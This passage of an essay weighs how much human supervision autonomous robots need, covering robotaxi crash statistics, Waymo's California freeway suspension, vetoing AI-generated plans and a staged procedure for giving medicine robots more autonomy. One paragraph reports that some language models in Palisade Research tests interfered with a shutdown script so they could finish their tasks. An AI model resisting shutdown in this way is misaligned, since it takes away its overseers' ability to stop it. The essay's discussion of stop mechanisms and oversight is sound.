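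Any fatal crash raises the required mileage, even if the robot was not at fault, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and somebody in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, so a fleet would need 286 million miles to show it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough to judge deaths separately.

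Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes less time to collect enough data on them. But a fleet could in principle have few injuries and still fail badly in some rare situation, so the two measures aren't simply interchangeable.

### Taking people out and putting them back

Waymo began driverless tests in Phoenix in 2017. In October 2018 California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave it the state's first permit to test without a safety driver. The permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with limits of up to 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). As Coren notes, the state also required companies to monitor such test cars at all times, so supervision continued from elsewhere after the driver left the car.

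Tesla reduced supervision faster and with less outside control. It opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Texas did not require a state permit for this at the time. Teoh and colleagues could not have checked a service like Tesla's, because companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures and no national rule requires them to.

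| Date | Change | What prompted it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Waymo may test in California with no safety driver | Waymo's application | The state |
| November 2025 | Waymo takes passengers on California freeways | Years of freeway testing | Waymo, under its permits |
| January 2026 | Tesla removes the employee from some Austin cars | Its own view that the software was ready | Tesla |
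| May 2026 | Waymo stops freeway rides | Cars entered construction zones | Waymo |
| From late July 2026 | Waymo gradually restores them | Its own corrections | Waymo |
| 11 November 2026 | California bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways | Cars entered a construction zone again, and one tried to pass police | The state |
| Soon afterwards | Waymo stops freeway rides in its other markets | California's action | Waymo |

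The May pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist (2026) reported that it came a day after Waymo suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods. Waymo could act quickly in both cases because it didn't need anyone's permission to stop.

Waymo's decision to restart freeway rides proved to be the weak one. On 5 November three of its cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The department concluded that driverless freeway operation was an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that it reached this conclusion because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo can no longer decide alone when to restart these rides in California.

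Sataua reports that Waymo said the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in a crash rate. Waymo's published comparison also excludes freeways. A regulator that waited for injury figures to worsen would not have acted until a car had hit a road worker.

In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Adkins said that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. That is usually good advice, and one odd manoeuvre shouldn't stop a whole fleet. But three cars making the same mistake in one place suggests a fault that every car shares. The mistake also continued after a correction, which was evidence about how Waymo checks its repairs as well as about its cars.

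California's reversal was fairly narrow. Waymo's cars still drive themselves on ordinary streets, and the company continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The freeway tests could continue because Waymo still had people who knew how to supervise the car from inside.

The state has also created a much quicker way to withdraw robots from a small area. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can send a company an electronic order for its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The company must also answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, which should prevent the long waits dispatchers had during the San Francisco power cut.

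### Why supervisors come to look unnecessary

Labour cost is the obvious pressure to reduce supervision, although remote assistance already costs little per ride. Competition adds to this pressure, because if one company removes staff from its cars and wins customers with lower fares, its rivals will struggle to explain to investors why they still pay people to ride in theirs. Companies are also somewhat embarrassed to keep workers their advertising doesn't mention. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis are "highly automated" but depend on many people behind the scenes, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about this.

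Supervisors' jobs are also harder to justify when they have little to do. A manager reviewing a month of records may find thousands of answers that changed nothing and conclude that the staff are a formality. Uber made a related judgement when it removed the second operator from its test cars.

A rough calculation shows why this reasoning is unsafe. Keeping 70 assistants on duty all year at an assumed $30 an hour costs about $18 million. American transport officials value one prevented death at roughly $13 million when assessing road projects. On that valuation, the assistants would be worth their pay if they prevented about three deaths every two years, even if they did nothing else useful. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have between four and five fatal crashes a year at the human rate, and a better fleet would have fewer. Nobody could reliably detect one or two additional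 deaths in a year or two of crash records. The company would have to examine the assistants' answers to find the few that had kept a car out of danger.

The roboticist Robin Murphy began research on disaster robots in 1995 and has helped use them in disasters since the World Trade Center rescue effort in 2001. Her case studies of how they performed led the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues to formulate "Robin Murphy's law" in 2004. According to the law, robots in use will fall short of their intended autonomy, which will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problem.

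The second part is more useful for staffing. A company that expects its cars to handle dark traffic lights alone will not build a large team to answer questions about them. When the cars turn out to need confirmation after all, there are too few people to respond, much as happened in San Francisco.

Murphy's law is a generalisation from field experience and can't be used to predict how far a robot will fall short of its designers' plans. Some robots do catch up, such as the delivery robots in Seoul, which need far fewer operators than when the service began. The law is still a good reason to cut staff only after the robot has shown that it no longer needs them, rather than on the date set in the business plan.

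### When the machine plans better than its supervisor

So far, a supervisor with enough time and a clear picture has usually been able to recognise a bad decision. For example, anyone can see that a school bus has its stop arms out. This may change when general-purpose AI models, which can plan many kinds of task, control a robot. A person could find nothing obviously wrong with a 400-step plan and approve it without being able to judge it.

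Rejecting plans can also increase the number of dangerous ones. Suppose an AI model makes 10,000 plans for a warehouse robot, of which 10 are dangerous. Its supervisor catches three of those, but also rejects 5 percent of the good plans, or about 500, because they look strange. If the supervisor replaces each rejected plan with their own, and one in 100 of those is dangerous, the replacements add about five dangerous plans to the seven the supervisor missed. The total rises from 10 to 12.

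The supervisor is still useful here, but a veto should make the model produce another plan. If it did, and the new plans were as safe as the rest, the total would fall to seven or eight. People can also keep the decisions that don't require them to plan better than the model, such as what the robot is for, which areas it must stay out of and how much damage is acceptable. A separate, simple controller can enforce a speed or force limit whatever the model plans. Engineers can test a plan in simulation, as they did for the Perseverance rover.

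In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank AI agents by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, because errors can spread further before anyone intervenes, and that agents at the highest level should not be developed. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

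How their conclusion applies to robots depends on their definition of full autonomy. A robotaxi with no remote assistants would be fully autonomous in the sense that no person could intervene, but it doesn't write new code for itself as it drives. An agent that does write its own code could have someone watching it all day. Tosin Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must Not Be Fully Autonomous* (2025), but their criterion for full autonomy is that the machine can develop its own objectives. The robotaxi figures therefore don't refute either paper, even though they show that giving up some control can make people safer.

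A better reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that risk depends on what a machine can reach as well as on how freely it acts. An agent that writes its own code inside a sealed simulation can do less physical harm than a simple program running a crane. Another reply is that if a fully autonomous rescue robot would find more survivors, a general ban would leave some people trapped. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that when a machine rewrites its own program, nobody can predict the limits of its behaviour well enough to know beforehand that it would find more survivors. That answer is persuasive for now, but it depends on current evidence, so it supports a high standard of proof more than a permanent ban.

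If a person can't judge the robot's plan, being able to stop the robot matters more, but a stop command helps only if the robot obeys it. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some language models interfered with a script meant to shut them down, apparently to finish a set of maths problems. These models weren't controlling robots, but a model that does could have the same tendency.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

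The rule about failing is a good one for robots, since the models in Palisade's tests were trying to complete their work. But a written rule is not evidence that a model will follow it. An operating organisation should test whether the model obeys stop commands at awkward moments, such as just before it finishes a long job. The organisation should also have a stop that doesn't pass through the model at all, like the red button on a factory robot that cuts power to the motors. But a care robot that loses power while lifting a patient may drop them, so stopping has to put the robot in a safe state.

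### A procedure for changing the level of autonomy

Suppose the nursing service wants its medicine robots to release late doses without asking a nurse. At present a nurse decides each time. The service could proceed as follows.

1. *Name the decision.* "Less supervision" is too vague to test. The service could propose that robots release late doses by themselves only for medicines that the doctor has marked as safe to take up to four hours late.

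2. *Record what the robot would do alone.* For each request, the robot stores its own answer before the nurse gives one, but acts only on the nurse's. When the two disagree, a pharmacist decides which was right without knowing whose was whose. This gives the comparison that the robotaxi figures lack.

3. *Set an acceptable error rate and collect enough cases.* If the service will accept one dangerous release in 1,000, it needs 3,000 requests in which the robot made no dangerous choice. With five late patients a day, this would take 600 days. It could share records with other services that use the same robot and software, or keep the nurses.

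4. *Get an outside test of rare situations.* Ordinary records contain few of these. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a closed track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for, and crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They learned this without putting anyone on a public road at risk.

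5. *Separate the authority to raise autonomy from the authority to lower it.* Any nurse on duty should be able to restore approval at once. Raising autonomy should need two named people who have read the evidence, and at least one of them should have no responsibility for the staffing budget. Both should sign a record of their reasons.

6. *Start with a small trial.* The service might begin with 30 of its 300 robots for three months and keep the usual number of nurses on duty. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes this as common practice for automated vehicles, where companies begin with a few cars and add more if no surprises occur. It cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that such caution is unavoidable, because a claim of very high reliability always has some chance of being wrong. If the software changes in a way that could affect late doses, the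 service should repeat the tests.

7. *Write down the triggers for reversal before the trial starts.* One release that contradicts the patient's record should return every robot with that software to nurse approval, even if the patient is unharmed. Other triggers could be a new type of medicine, a robot that ignores a stop command, or a rise in the errors that pharmacists find in a monthly sample. Managers who choose the triggers after an incident will be tempted to choose ones that it didn't meet.

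8. *Treat restoration as a new decision.* After a reversal, the service should reproduce the failure, show that the correction prevents it, and try variations that the engineers didn't have in mind. Someone outside the team that made the correction should approve the restart.

The service also has to budget for a possible return to closer supervision. If it dismisses the nurses as soon as the trial succeeds and later needs to reverse the decision, 300 robots will be holding late doses with nobody trained to decide about them. It should keep some nurses in practice on real requests, perhaps one in ten, until the robots have been through at least one winter of illness, staff shortages and network faults.
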